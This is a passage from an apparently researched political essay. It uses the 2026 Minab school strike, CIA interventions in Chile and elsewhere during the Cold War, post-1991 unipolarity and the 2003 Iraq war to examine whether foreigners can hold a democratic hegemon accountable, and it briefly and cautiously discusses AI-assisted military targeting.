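#### What reporters found

Journalists and independent investigators identified the United States as the likely attacker within about a week. They compared satellite images and matched a missile filmed near the school to the Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had done it. Gizmodo noted that even his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would not back him up and said only that the matter was under investigation.

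Four days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a Washington Post report that the school had been on an American target list. An American official also told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation, according to The Public's Radio. Within two weeks, the American press had contradicted the president on a matter of war, with help from people in his own government.

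Later reporting showed how the mistake had probably happened. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explained that the site had changed but the military had not properly updated its record of it. The Decoder, summarising reporting by other outlets, said the military had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school. In July CNN reported that users had ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information was out of date.

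Reporters also found that the Pentagon had recently weakened its efforts to prevent such mistakes. According to ProPublica, about 200 people had worked on reducing civilian harm, by mapping where civilians were before an attack and investigating what had gone wrong afterwards. NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut about 90 per cent of an office that Congress had required for this purpose, and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had one person left working on civilian casualties. NPR did not present the cuts as the proven cause of the strike.

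In 2021 The New York Times published findings from the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East. In one case American forces attacked a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after seeing a man drag a heavy object into it, and the object turned out to be a child. The military found no wrongdoing in any of the failures that the newspaper singled out. But the reporting, together with a mistaken strike in Kabul the same year, helped persuade the Biden administration to expand its work on civilian protection. Domestic scrutiny had helped correct errors that harmed people who could not vote in American elections. The correction lasted until a new administration decided it did not want the programme, and few American voters had a personal stake in keeping it.

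#### What Congress and the Pentagon did

In March, 46 senators, none of them Republicans, wrote to demand answers about the strike, and 120 House Democrats sent a similar letter. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the military then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is plausible, but the Pentagon does not seem to have hurried. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence.

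Lawmakers asked the Pentagon again on 13 July to release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Whatever the motive, Americans voted without seeing the report, and the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

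The most serious attempt to punish anyone came from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. In one article, Massie blamed changes to civilian protection for contributing to the deaths in Minab. Hegseth dismissed the charges as "policy disagreements" (Toropin and Finley, *Hegseth slams his potential impeachment as a 'political spectacle'*, 2026). On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which NPR said effectively ended the attempt (*House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

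The vote to send the articles to committee was close. According to The Dispute Index's *Pete Hegseth impeachment proposals* (2026), Massie was the only Republican to vote against the motion, and 11 Democrats did not vote. If all 11 had joined him and nobody else had changed sides or turned up, the motion would have failed, 211 to 215. The House would then have had to consider the charges directly, but removing Hegseth would still have required the House to impeach him and two-thirds of the Senate to convict him.

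#### What is known about the role of AI

The military certainly used AI in the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system running on Palantir software, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The system reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude.

It is less certain whether AI helped cause this strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its summary, which says that the unreleased review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one factor, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command declined to comment on AI. No published evidence shows whether Claude had any part in choosing the school as a target.

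The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks the focus on AI puts too little blame on the military. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she compares the strike on the school in Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and the one in Kabul in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. Militaries can bomb the wrong building without AI systems such as Maven. AI may still have made an error more likely, because a team that has to approve hundreds of targets in a day has little time to question any one of them. But AI might also have prevented the strike, because software that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged the school for a person to check.

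#### Standards, information and sanctions

Grant and Keohane's three parts of accountability were met to very different degrees after Minab. Few disputed the basic standard. Hegseth insisted that the United States never targets civilians, and the law of war requires attackers to take care to verify their targets. Just Security points out that the neighbouring naval buildings were a lawful target, so the argument is about the school and about what the law requires when intelligence is wrong. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility.

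Public access to information was the most impressive part. Readers anywhere could learn which weapon hit the school, why the building was probably on the list and which safeguards the Pentagon had cut. An autocracy would probably have made this much harder. In 2023 a Russian court sentenced the journalist Maria Ponomarenko to six years in prison for a post about the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol, Ukraine, where hundreds of civilians had taken shelter. The contrast is good evidence that outsiders can find out more about a democracy's abuses than about an autocracy's, even when the democracy's government withholds its own report.

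The sanctions were much weaker. Nobody is publicly known to have lost a job, rank or pay over the strike, and a lawsuit by the families would face serious obstacles in American courts. The military responded better to the 2015 strike on the medical facility in Afghanistan, publishing a redacted report within seven months and disciplining 16 people, though it charged none of them with a crime. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, it had not published a report.

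Republicans did suffer defeats in the midterm elections, and according to O'Connor, both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. Future presidents may remember that. But the war had also dragged on and cut off oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, so voters had plenty of reasons to dislike it that were unrelated to Iranian children. They would have punished the government for an unsuccessful war even if no missile had hit the school, and they might have spared it after a quick victory despite the strike.

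Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could then subpoena the Pentagon's report. Even if the report is damning, Americans will not vote for a president again until November 2028, and the constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term.

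## Cold War interventions against other governments

During the Cold War, American governments secretly tried to overthrow dozens of foreign governments, and voters often learned the details only years later. By contrast, American reporters took less than two weeks to show that the United States had probably hit the school in Minab. The Cold War also offers the closest thing to a fair comparison between a democratic and an autocratic hegemon, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both strong enough to interfere in distant countries.

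### Attempts to replace governments

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled the most complete list of American operations for *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She searched the National Archives, several presidential libraries and collections of declassified documents, and found 64 covert and 6 overt attempts to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. The covert ones included assassination plots, coups, secret help for election candidates and weapons for rebels. O'Rourke counted an attempt as a success if a US-backed government took power. By that standard, 25 of the covert attempts (39 per cent) succeeded, compared with about two-thirds of the overt ones, though six overt cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

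Success depended heavily on the kind of operation, as a discussion of the book by Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, explains.

| Type of operation | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance | The first 18 failed, and the first success came in Afghanistan in 1989 |
| Preventive | Stop a state from becoming a threat later, for example by joining a rival alliance | About half succeeded |
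| Hegemonic | Keep a weaker state in the region subordinate | About half succeeded |

US interventions were most likely to succeed against weak democracies allied to the United States, the governments that threatened it least. These governments were probably also the easiest to undermine, since a foreign intelligence service has more people to pay in a country with free newspapers and legal opposition parties.

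*Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019) reports O'Rourke's finding that 44 of the 64 covert operations supported authoritarian forces. Most targets were not liberal democracies, but O'Rourke found that at least six operations aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect this of elected leaders who want compliant partners abroad.

In roughly 40 per cent of the covert cases, a civil war began within ten years, and in more than 55 per cent the government carried out a mass killing, according to a summary of O'Rourke's figures by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes military intervention. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the CIA looked for countries that already had an armed or organised opposition. But O'Rourke found that targeted states had more civil wars and mass killings than other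 states, especially when the government survived the attempt.

The totals are not exact. O'Rourke (2017) earlier gave the number of covert attempts as 66 in *Article Review 76*, and nobody can count operations that are still secret.

#### Interference in elections

A foreign power can also help one side win an election without overthrowing anyone. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to do this, openly or secretly. The United States intervened in 81 and Moscow in 36. These were about one in nine of the competitive national elections held in that period, and Levin estimated that the help raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average.

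The American total is higher partly because the Soviet Union had abolished competitive elections in the countries it controlled most closely. The United States also sometimes helped parties that governed democratically, such as the Italian Christian Democrats in 1948. But Levin found that election interference tended to reduce democracy later. In Guyana, according to the Cato Institute, Forbes Burnham's party won with CIA help and then used the fraud techniques it had learned to turn the country into a dictatorship.

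### Chile, 1970 to 1976

By 1970 Chile had been under unbroken constitutional rule for 38 years. Salvador Allende, a socialist running for president for the fourth time, promised to redistribute income and nationalise the copper mines, in which American companies had large investments. On 4 September he came first with just over 36 per cent of the vote. Since nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress would choose between the top two candidates on 24 October.

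#### What Nixon ordered, and who knew

On 15 September President Nixon told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to organise a military coup before Allende could take office. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and John Mitchell, the attorney general, were also in the room. Helms's handwritten notes include the phrase "make the economy scream". The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the notes as the only known record of an American president ordering the covert overthrow of an elected leader.

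*Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report of the US Senate's Church Committee, describes two plans that the US government then pursued at once. Under Track I, it used propaganda and economic pressure to persuade the outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, to block Allende, either through a manoeuvre in Chile's Congress or by accepting a coup. In six weeks the CIA placed at least 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items in the Latin American and European media, but Frei refused to interfere.

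Nixon told the CIA not to inform the State Department, the Defense Department or the American ambassador in Chile about Track II, the coup he had ordered. The CIA also kept it from the 40 Committee, the group of senior officials who were supposed to review major covert operations. In a memo from that year, quoted by Democracy Now!, the CIA told staff to keep the "American hand" well hidden. One of the main sets of White House files on Chile contains little or nothing about Track II, according to State Department historians.

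In October the CIA made 21 contacts with Chilean military and police officers, and promised strong American support to those willing to stage a coup. General René Schneider, the army's commander, was an obstacle because he insisted on obeying the constitution. On 22 October a group of plotters shot him while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later. The Church Committee concluded that this was probably not the group the CIA had armed. The coup failed, and Congress confirmed Allende as president.

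The CIA then spent several million dollars on opposition parties and newspapers, while the American government discouraged lending to Chile. Nixon said publicly that he was ready to have whatever relationship Chile wanted. In 1973 a senior State Department official told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had not intervened in Chilean politics or paid any party.

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew Allende. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States took a direct part, although for more than two months the CIA had been receiving reports of the plotters' plans. The coup also had strong domestic causes, including runaway inflation and a bitter conflict between Allende and the opposition majority in Congress. General Augusto Pinochet closed Congress and ruled until 1990. Official Chilean commissions later found that his regime had killed or forcibly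 disappeared more than 3,000 people and imprisoned or tortured tens of thousands.

#### How Americans found out

| Date | Event | What American voters could know |
|---|---|---|
| September 1970 | Nixon orders a coup | Nothing |
| November 1972 | Nixon wins re-election | Leaked company papers had suggested a plot, and officials denied it |
| September 1973 | The military overthrows Allende | Officials deny any involvement |
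| September 1974 | *The New York Times* reports the CIA's campaign against Allende | The campaign's approximate cost, but not Nixon's order |
| Late 1975 | The Church Committee publishes its findings | Nixon's order and most of the main facts |

Voters could have punished Nixon in 1972, but they did not yet know about his order. By the time it became public, he had resigned over Watergate.

The CIA's actions in Chile became public partly because Congressman Michael Harrington was persistent. Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50* describes how, in June 1974, he twice read the transcript of secret testimony by William Colby, the CIA's director. He realised that it contradicted what Kissinger and others had told Congress, and he pressed senators for an inquiry. A summary of the testimony reached *The New York Times* that September. The Senate did not set up the Church Committee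 until January 1975, and it did so partly because of anger over the newspaper's report a month earlier that the CIA had spied on American citizens at home.

Gerald Ford's administration, which succeeded Nixon's, resisted the committee's investigation at every stage. The National Security Archive (2025) has published documents in which Kissinger, by then secretary of state, tells his staff to refuse the committee's requests and Ford decides to oppose a public hearing on Chile. The White House withheld Kissinger's written case for undermining Allende, and Kissinger did not tell the committee that he had transcripts of his phone calls. The CIA hid a $35,000 payment that helped Schneider's killers flee. Colby offered a compromise in which the only covert operation to get a public hearing or report would be the one in Chile. The committee's studies of Congo, Indonesia, Laos and a fourth country,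 whose name is censored, remain secret half a century later.

In Grant and Keohane's terms, accountability requires a standard, information and the ability to impose a sanction. The standard was never in doubt, since officials would have had less reason to deny overthrowing an elected government if they had thought it acceptable. But information was missing, and without it no one could impose a sanction. O'Rourke quotes Helms as saying that covert action was meant to ensure that the president "was not held responsible".

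The disclosures had some political effect. Jimmy Carter attacked Ford over Chile in a televised debate in October 1976 and won the election a month later, though the economy and Watergate mattered far more to voters. Helms was the only prominent official to face criminal punishment, receiving a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence in 1977. He was punished for failing to testify fully to Congress, which violated senators' right to the truth, and not for interfering with Chileans' right to choose their government.

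#### The new rules, and what Chileans gained

Congress and the president changed the rules in three main ways. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 required the president to personally approve each covert CIA operation as important to national security and to report it to committees of Congress. In February 1976 President Ford issued an order banning political assassination. That May the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies.

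These reforms made it harder for a president to deny knowing about an operation, and they gave some members of Congress a chance to object. But those members answered to American voters, and the rules did not forbid overthrowing a foreign government. Presidents could also break the rules, as Ronald Reagan did in 1986 when he sold weapons to Iran and hid the sales from Congress for ten months.

The reforms did not end the practice either. The United States launched 16 new covert attempts at regime change in the last decade of the Cold War, according to the discussion by Rovner and colleagues. That rate, 1.6 a year, was about average for the whole Cold War. The reforms may have had a temporary effect, since Ford was the only Cold War president who authorised no operation to maintain American dominance in the Western Hemisphere.

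Chileans did benefit somewhat from the scandal. Their military's orders for American weapons rose from $15 million in the 1973 financial year to $76 million in 1974, but Congress then stopped military aid and, in 1976, banned arms sales to the regime. Years later, declassified American documents helped Chilean judges and victims' families establish what had happened. In 1988 the United States openly funded voter registration before the referendum that led to Pinochet's departure.

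All of this came too late to restore the government Chileans had elected. When British campaigners ended apprenticeship in the West Indies, Parliament could free the apprentices by changing the law. By 1975 Congress could stop helping Pinochet but had no comparable power to remove him.

### American and Soviet interventions compared

Cases like Chile show that a democracy can do great harm abroad, but judging between possible hegemons also requires knowing whether the Soviet Union did more. *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) tried to measure this. It used declassified documents and histories to identify countries where the CIA or the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had installed a leader or kept one in power. It divided the Cold War into five-year periods and compared 127 countries by how much of the next period each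 spent under a dictatorship. A country counted as democratic only if a government had left office there after an election, so holding rigged elections was not enough.

The main difficulty is that a superpower might have intervened in countries where democracy was already failing. The researchers accounted for each country's income, growth and earlier level of democracy, but other differences could remain, so they also used geography. The United States was less likely to intervene close to Moscow, where it risked a strong Soviet response. The Soviet Union was less likely to intervene in the Americas or western Europe, which were inside the American security perimeter by May 1945. If location affected democracy only by making interventions more or less likely, the researchers could use it to separate the effect of an intervention from the reasons for it.

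| | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where the intelligence service helped install a leader | 24 | 16 |
| Share of all country-periods with a successful intervention | 26% | 11% |
| Added time under dictatorship, without using geography | 5 points | 5 points |
| Added time under dictatorship, using geography | 24 points | 24 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the last estimate | 7 to 41 points | 0 to 47 points |

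An increase of 24 percentage points means about 14 more months of dictatorship over the following five years. The paper reports its main results as declines in democracy of 36 per cent after American interventions and 33 per cent after Soviet ones, and describes the two as equally harmful.

"Equally" is too strong, because the ranges are so wide that one superpower could have done much more damage than the other without the study detecting the difference. Without the assumption about geography, the estimated effect falls to about three extra months of dictatorship. That assumption may not hold, because countries near Moscow differ from distant ones in many ways that could affect democracy directly. When Easterly and colleagues used expert ratings of democracy instead, their main estimate for American interventions was no longer statistically significant. They trusted those ratings less because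 Western experts had often classed countries under American influence as democracies even though no government there had lost power through an election.

In a later journal article, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?*, Berger, Corvalan and colleagues (2013) drew more cautious conclusions. They again found that democracy declined when the United States propped up a leader. The effect of Soviet interventions was similar in size but not consistently statistically significant. The damage faded once an intervention ended, although it was large when the intervention was long.

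Neither version measures how cruel a dictatorship was, so a regime that closed newspapers counts the same as one that massacred villagers. The studies are therefore weak evidence that the superpowers were equally bad for the people living under their clients. They are better evidence against claiming, as an advocate of a democratic hegemon might, that a country tends to end up more democratic when a democracy chooses its leaders than when an autocracy does.

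### Whether allies and poorer states met different hegemons

The superpowers behaved very differently in Europe. In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, promised free elections and announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Soviet troops invaded on 4 November. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, some 200,000 fled the country, and the authorities hanged Nagy in 1958.

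In 1968, the leaders of Czechoslovakia tried to avoid Hungary's fate. They relaxed censorship but promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact, so their country was much less of a military threat to Moscow than Hungary had been. The Soviet Union and several allies invaded in August anyway. When eight people protested in Red Square, the police arrested them within minutes. Soviet citizens had nothing like a Church Committee, and their government did not condemn the invasion until December 1989.

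American allies in western Europe could defy the United States with much milder consequences. The United States let France leave NATO's military command, and it tolerated Britain's refusal to send troops to Vietnam and West Germany's independent negotiations with the communist bloc. It did interfere in Italy, where the CIA secretly funded the communists' opponents for years. This compromised Italian elections, but they continued, and the communists remained a large legal party.

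Portugal is a useful comparison with Chile because Kissinger dealt with both. Communists joined the government of Portugal, a NATO member, after a revolution ended its dictatorship in 1974. Kissinger was deeply pessimistic, but the American ambassador, Frank Carlucci, and several European governments argued for supporting the democratic left. Chile had fewer powerful supporters to argue for patience. Portugal's Socialists won the 1975 election with foreign funding, and the country became a stable democracy.

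Poorer countries closer to the United States had a very different experience. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, who had taken land from an American fruit company. About 200,000 people were killed in the civil war that began in 1960, most of them by the state. In 1965 the United States sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic during an uprising to restore Juan Bosch, the elected president whom the army had removed two years earlier.

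The American invasion of the Dominican Republic resembles the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, since in each case a superpower feared losing a small neighbour to the other side. American troops left in 1966, after an election that Bosch lost in an atmosphere of intimidation, whereas Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia until 1991.

So the United States was, in effect, a different kind of hegemon in western Europe than in Central America. Democracy alone does not explain how it treated a country, because Portugal was a dictatorship when it joined NATO and Chile was a democracy when the United States intervened against its government. A country's wealth, military usefulness and supporters in Washington also mattered. The Soviet Union also treated countries differently. Finland kept its elections and market economy as long as its foreign policy did not alarm Moscow.

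### Can secret interventions fit the democratic peace?

Operations against elected governments challenge the view that democracies do not fight each other. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* gives the usual replies. One is that the targets were not stable, long-established democracies. Another is that covert action is not war, which researchers usually define as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A third is that secrecy kept the public and Congress from applying democratic norms, and that leaders may have chosen secrecy because those norms ruled out anything more violent.

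The reply that the target countries were unstable is stronger for Guatemala than for Chile. Guatemala had been a democracy for only ten years when the CIA intervened, but Chile had a longer unbroken record of constitutional rule than West Germany or Italy.

Poznansky (2013), in *Stasis or Decay?*, argues that when a democracy's leaders expect another country's democracy to collapse, they stop treating it as a fellow democracy and become willing to use covert force against it. He tested this argument on Chile, where it fits the fear in Washington that Allende would turn the country into another Cuba.

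According to Duck of Minerva (2015), a blog on international relations, the scholar Tarak Barkawi objected that Poznansky's theory gives democratic peace theory a "get out of jail free" card. American leaders defined democracy in a way that excluded governments they opposed, so their predictions cannot be taken at face value. Poznansky could fairly answer that he is explaining their decisions, not excusing them. But even if he is right about their motives, his theory gives foreigners little reassurance, because a country's protection would depend on a forecast that the hegemon could then help to bring about. In Chile, the CIA warned voters that Allende would bring dictatorship while it was trying to arrange a military coup.

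The definition of war is reasonable for researchers, who need to count similar events together. It matters much less to the people affected, such as the victims of Pinochet, who came to power in a coup that did not qualify as a war between states.

The argument that hiding an operation shows respect for democratic norms has more support. In *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace*, Crandall, Cox and colleagues found that the United States commonly used covert force against democracies, which they attribute to leaders' need to look legitimate to their own citizens. Good Authority's *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?* similarly argues that a democratic government will use open violence only if it expects to persuade the public that the violence is justified. On this account, voters' norms probably spared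 some countries an invasion.

But leaders had other reasons for secrecy. O'Rourke found that in Guatemala and Chile, American policymakers knew an invasion was more likely to work but thought the stakes too low to justify sending troops. Autocracies also hid their interventions. Preble describes how Stalin concealed the Soviet role in the Korean War by ordering pilots to communicate in memorised Chinese phrases. Stalin did not have to worry about voters, so a government's secrecy is good evidence of democratic norms only if there is some sign that public opinion was the reason for it.

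Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, used declassified documents to test three versions of democratic peace theory against the US covert intervention in Chile. The case contradicted the versions based on shared norms and on checks and balances. It fitted the third, winning-coalition theory, better but not perfectly. Under that theory, elected leaders should avoid conspicuous failures, but Nixon approved a plan that was unlikely to work and likely to become public if it failed.

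### How far rivalry explains the record

A defender of the United States could say that these were emergency measures against a dangerous rival, and that a hegemon without a rival would not need them. There is a lot of truth in this. O'Rourke concludes that American leaders mainly sought security, and many operations were direct attempts to weaken the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union was also funding communist parties and arming clients, so American restraint did not guarantee that a country's people could choose freely.

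Cold War rivalry explains the US intervention in Chile less well. In September 1970, the CIA concluded that the United States had no vital interests there and that an Allende government would not significantly change the military balance. It expected mainly economic losses and a psychological setback. In the memo that the White House later kept from the Church Committee, Kissinger warned Nixon that a successful elected Marxist government might inspire imitators, especially in Italy, so Allende's democratic legitimacy was part of what made him seem dangerous.

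There is also some evidence of commercial motives. Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism?*, found that countries bought far more American goods after CIA interventions. The increase was concentrated in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive, which suggests that these countries' governments were favouring American companies. O'Rourke, however, found no general increase in trade after successful regime changes. *Commercial Imperialism?* also counted governments that the CIA merely kept in power, which may explain some of the difference. If its finding is right, an American government could gain from controlling another country even when no rival threatened to take it.

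The United States had also intervened repeatedly in Latin America before it had a Soviet rival. It occupied Haiti in 1915 and the Dominican Republic in 1916, partly because it feared European powers but also to protect its investments and collect debts.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also restrained the United States. In eastern Europe, American leaders ruled out open intervention because it might have started a nuclear war, and in western Europe they needed to keep allies who might otherwise have become neutral. A hegemon with a decisive AI lead would have less reason to worry about a rival gaining influence in a country like Chile, but it would also have less to fear from invading such a country.

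## American conduct without a rival since 1991

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and for about two decades no other country came close to matching American military power. This period is the nearest precedent for a democracy with no military equal, and Cold War rivalry cannot explain what the United States did then.

Even then, the United States had much less freedom than a decisive AI lead would give it. It could not attack a nuclear-armed country without risking its own cities. It needed its allies' bases, airspace and money, and its wars took enough lives and tax money for voters to notice. An AI hegemon might escape all these limits. American restraint since 1991 is therefore weak evidence that such a state would restrain itself. American abuses are stronger evidence of how it would act, unless they came from needs that AI would remove.

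### Whether a single dominant power brings peace

Political scientists call a world with one dominant state and no equal rival unipolar. In the 1990s many expected this arrangement to end soon. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that it would last and that it favoured peace. The worst wars of the past had grown out of contests for leadership, he reasoned, and no state could now contest American leadership. Weaker powers would side with the United States because opposing it was hopeless, and they would have less reason to compete with each other if everyone knew that the side the United States joined would win.

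In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agreed that great powers would not fight each other but thought that smaller countries were in more danger. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other. When there is only one superpower, the small country has no protector. It cannot be sure what the dominant state intends, so it may arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent this. War can follow even if the dominant state only wants to keep things as they are.

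Monteiro supported this with figures on wars between states. A "great-power year" in the table is one year in which one state was a great power.

| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | New wars involving a great power, per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row covers only the United States, which was at war in 13 of those 22 years. The row above averages it with the Soviet Union, which fought fewer wars of this kind. Korea and Vietnam alone kept the United States at war for about 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or 30 per cent. Measured against that figure, the share of years the United States spent at war roughly doubled after the Cold War, rather than almost quadrupling.

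Eleven of the 13 war years also come from Afghanistan and Iraq. Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of naming those two wars. He replied that the unipolar period was the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He thought American dominance had made these interventions possible but not inevitable, so the United States might learn from Iraq as it had from Vietnam.

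Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. Peace among the major powers greatly benefits foreigners, and a world war would have killed far more of them than the Iraq War did. But that peace does not protect people in a weak country that defies the hegemon.

Monteiro's theory also applies only to a dominant state that cannot control all the others. He counted every other nuclear power, even North Korea, as able to deter the United States. North Korea's government also concluded that nuclear weapons deter outsiders in 2011, when NATO helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier. The Cato Institute quotes North Korea's state news agency calling nuclear deterrence a "treasured sword" against outsiders. If a decisive AI lead made nuclear weapons useless, as Aschenbrenner expects, countries that can now deter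 the United States would become as vulnerable as Libya was.

#### Counting interventions

Wars are only a small part of how a powerful state uses force. Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, counted almost 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half took place after 1949, and more than a quarter after the Cold War. These shares imply about 2.4 a year from 1950 to 1990 and at least 3.4 a year from 1991 to 2019. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, still found a significant increase after 1990 when they controlled for earlier interventions and other influences.

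The definition includes threats and displays of force (Responsible Statecraft, 2022), so it can count sending a warship to discourage an attack as well as invading a country. The data are good evidence that the United States intervened more often once it had no rival, which would be surprising if it had intervened mainly to stop the Soviet Union. They don't establish whether the interventions left people in the target countries better or worse off. The individual cases are more useful for that.

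### Iraq in 2003

President George W. Bush argued that Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, was hiding chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones, and might help terrorists. Saddam had gassed Kurdish civilians, invaded two neighbours and obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, so even some governments that opposed the war suspected he had such weapons. Congress authorised force in October 2002 by large majorities.

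#### What outsiders could do

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted the UN Security Council to endorse an invasion of Iraq. They needed nine of its 15 votes and no veto. France threatened a veto, and they could not find nine votes. On 6 March 2003 Bush promised to call a vote regardless of how many votes they had. On 17 March the sponsors withdrew the resolution without a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March.

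Allies had slightly more effect. Germany, France and Canada refused to take part. Washington offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid to let about 62,000 American troops attack Iraq from its territory, but most Turks opposed the war, and parliament fell three votes short of approving the deployment. This fits the winning-coalition theory, since an elected parliament turned down money that a dictator might have accepted. The vote forced the Pentagon to change its invasion plan but did not stop the invasion, and Turkey lost the aid.

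Nobody imposed sanctions on the United States. In May 2003, nine weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers, with no votes against. The main penalty was that Americans had to pay for most of the war, whereas other governments had covered most of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War. Help of this kind seems to matter more to American leaders than foreign disapproval does. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity?* drew on interviews with senior policymakers and found that, in seeking UN or NATO support, they cared more about sharing the military burden and satisfying Congress than about avoiding retaliation in other policy areas.

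#### How many Iraqis died

Researchers have used different methods to estimate the deaths. The charity Iraq Body Count counts civilian deaths that appear in news reports and official records, so it misses some. Others surveyed households and scaled up the results: the Iraqi government with the World Health Organization, a team led by Gilbert Burnham in *The Lancet*, and a later team led by Amy Hagopian in *PLOS Medicine*.

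| Source | Deaths covered | Period from March 2003 | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Documented violent deaths of civilians | To end of 2011 | About 115,000 | None |
| Iraqi government and WHO | All violent deaths | To June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Burnham | All deaths above the pre-war rate | To July 2006 | 655,000 | 393,000 to 943,000 |
| Hagopian | All deaths above the pre-war rate | To mid-2011 | 405,000 | 48,000 to 751,000 |

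Burnham's estimate is by far the highest for its period, and many researchers doubt it. The other estimates suggest that well over 100,000 Iraqis died violently and that several hundred thousand may have died in all. Insurgents and militias killed most of the civilians, but they could do so because the invasion had destroyed the Iraqi state. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers also died.

#### What Americans knew, and how they voted

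Unlike the Chilean operation, the invasion of Iraq was public, and Americans learned fairly quickly that its main justification was false. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised the pre-war intelligence in July 2004. On 6 October the American-led search team reported that Iraq had possessed no stockpiles of banned weapons. Four weeks later, Bush won re-election with just over half the vote.

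Publishing the facts did not convince everyone. A University of Maryland survey that October found that 72 per cent of Bush's supporters still thought Iraq had possessed banned weapons or a major programme to make them. Other voters knew the truth and supported him for different reasons.

By the midterm elections of November 2006 the war in Iraq was going badly, and voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, resigned, but Bush then sent about 30,000 more troops. Violence in Iraq fell sharply over the next two years, partly because of those troops and partly because Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. If Bush had withdrawn, as many American voters wanted, more Iraqis might have died, so a president who answers to voters at home may not be helping people abroad.

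Barack Obama had opposed the invasion from the start, which helped him win the Democratic nomination in 2008. But in the general election, 63 per cent of voters told exit pollsters that the economy was the most important issue, and only 10 per cent named Iraq. Iraq's elected government negotiated the withdrawal date, pressing a reluctant Bush administration to accept a deadline of December 2011. Iraqis therefore gained some power over the occupation more than five years after it began, because the United States needed their government's agreement to stay.

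American institutions corrected one abuse largely for Iraqis' sake. In April 2004, journalists published photographs of American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers, and in 2005 Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees, after the Senate voted 90 to 9 for the ban. But no senior official was punished for the decision to invade Iraq. In 2016, nine years after Tony Blair left office, Britain's official inquiry concluded that his government had joined the war before exhausting the peaceful options.

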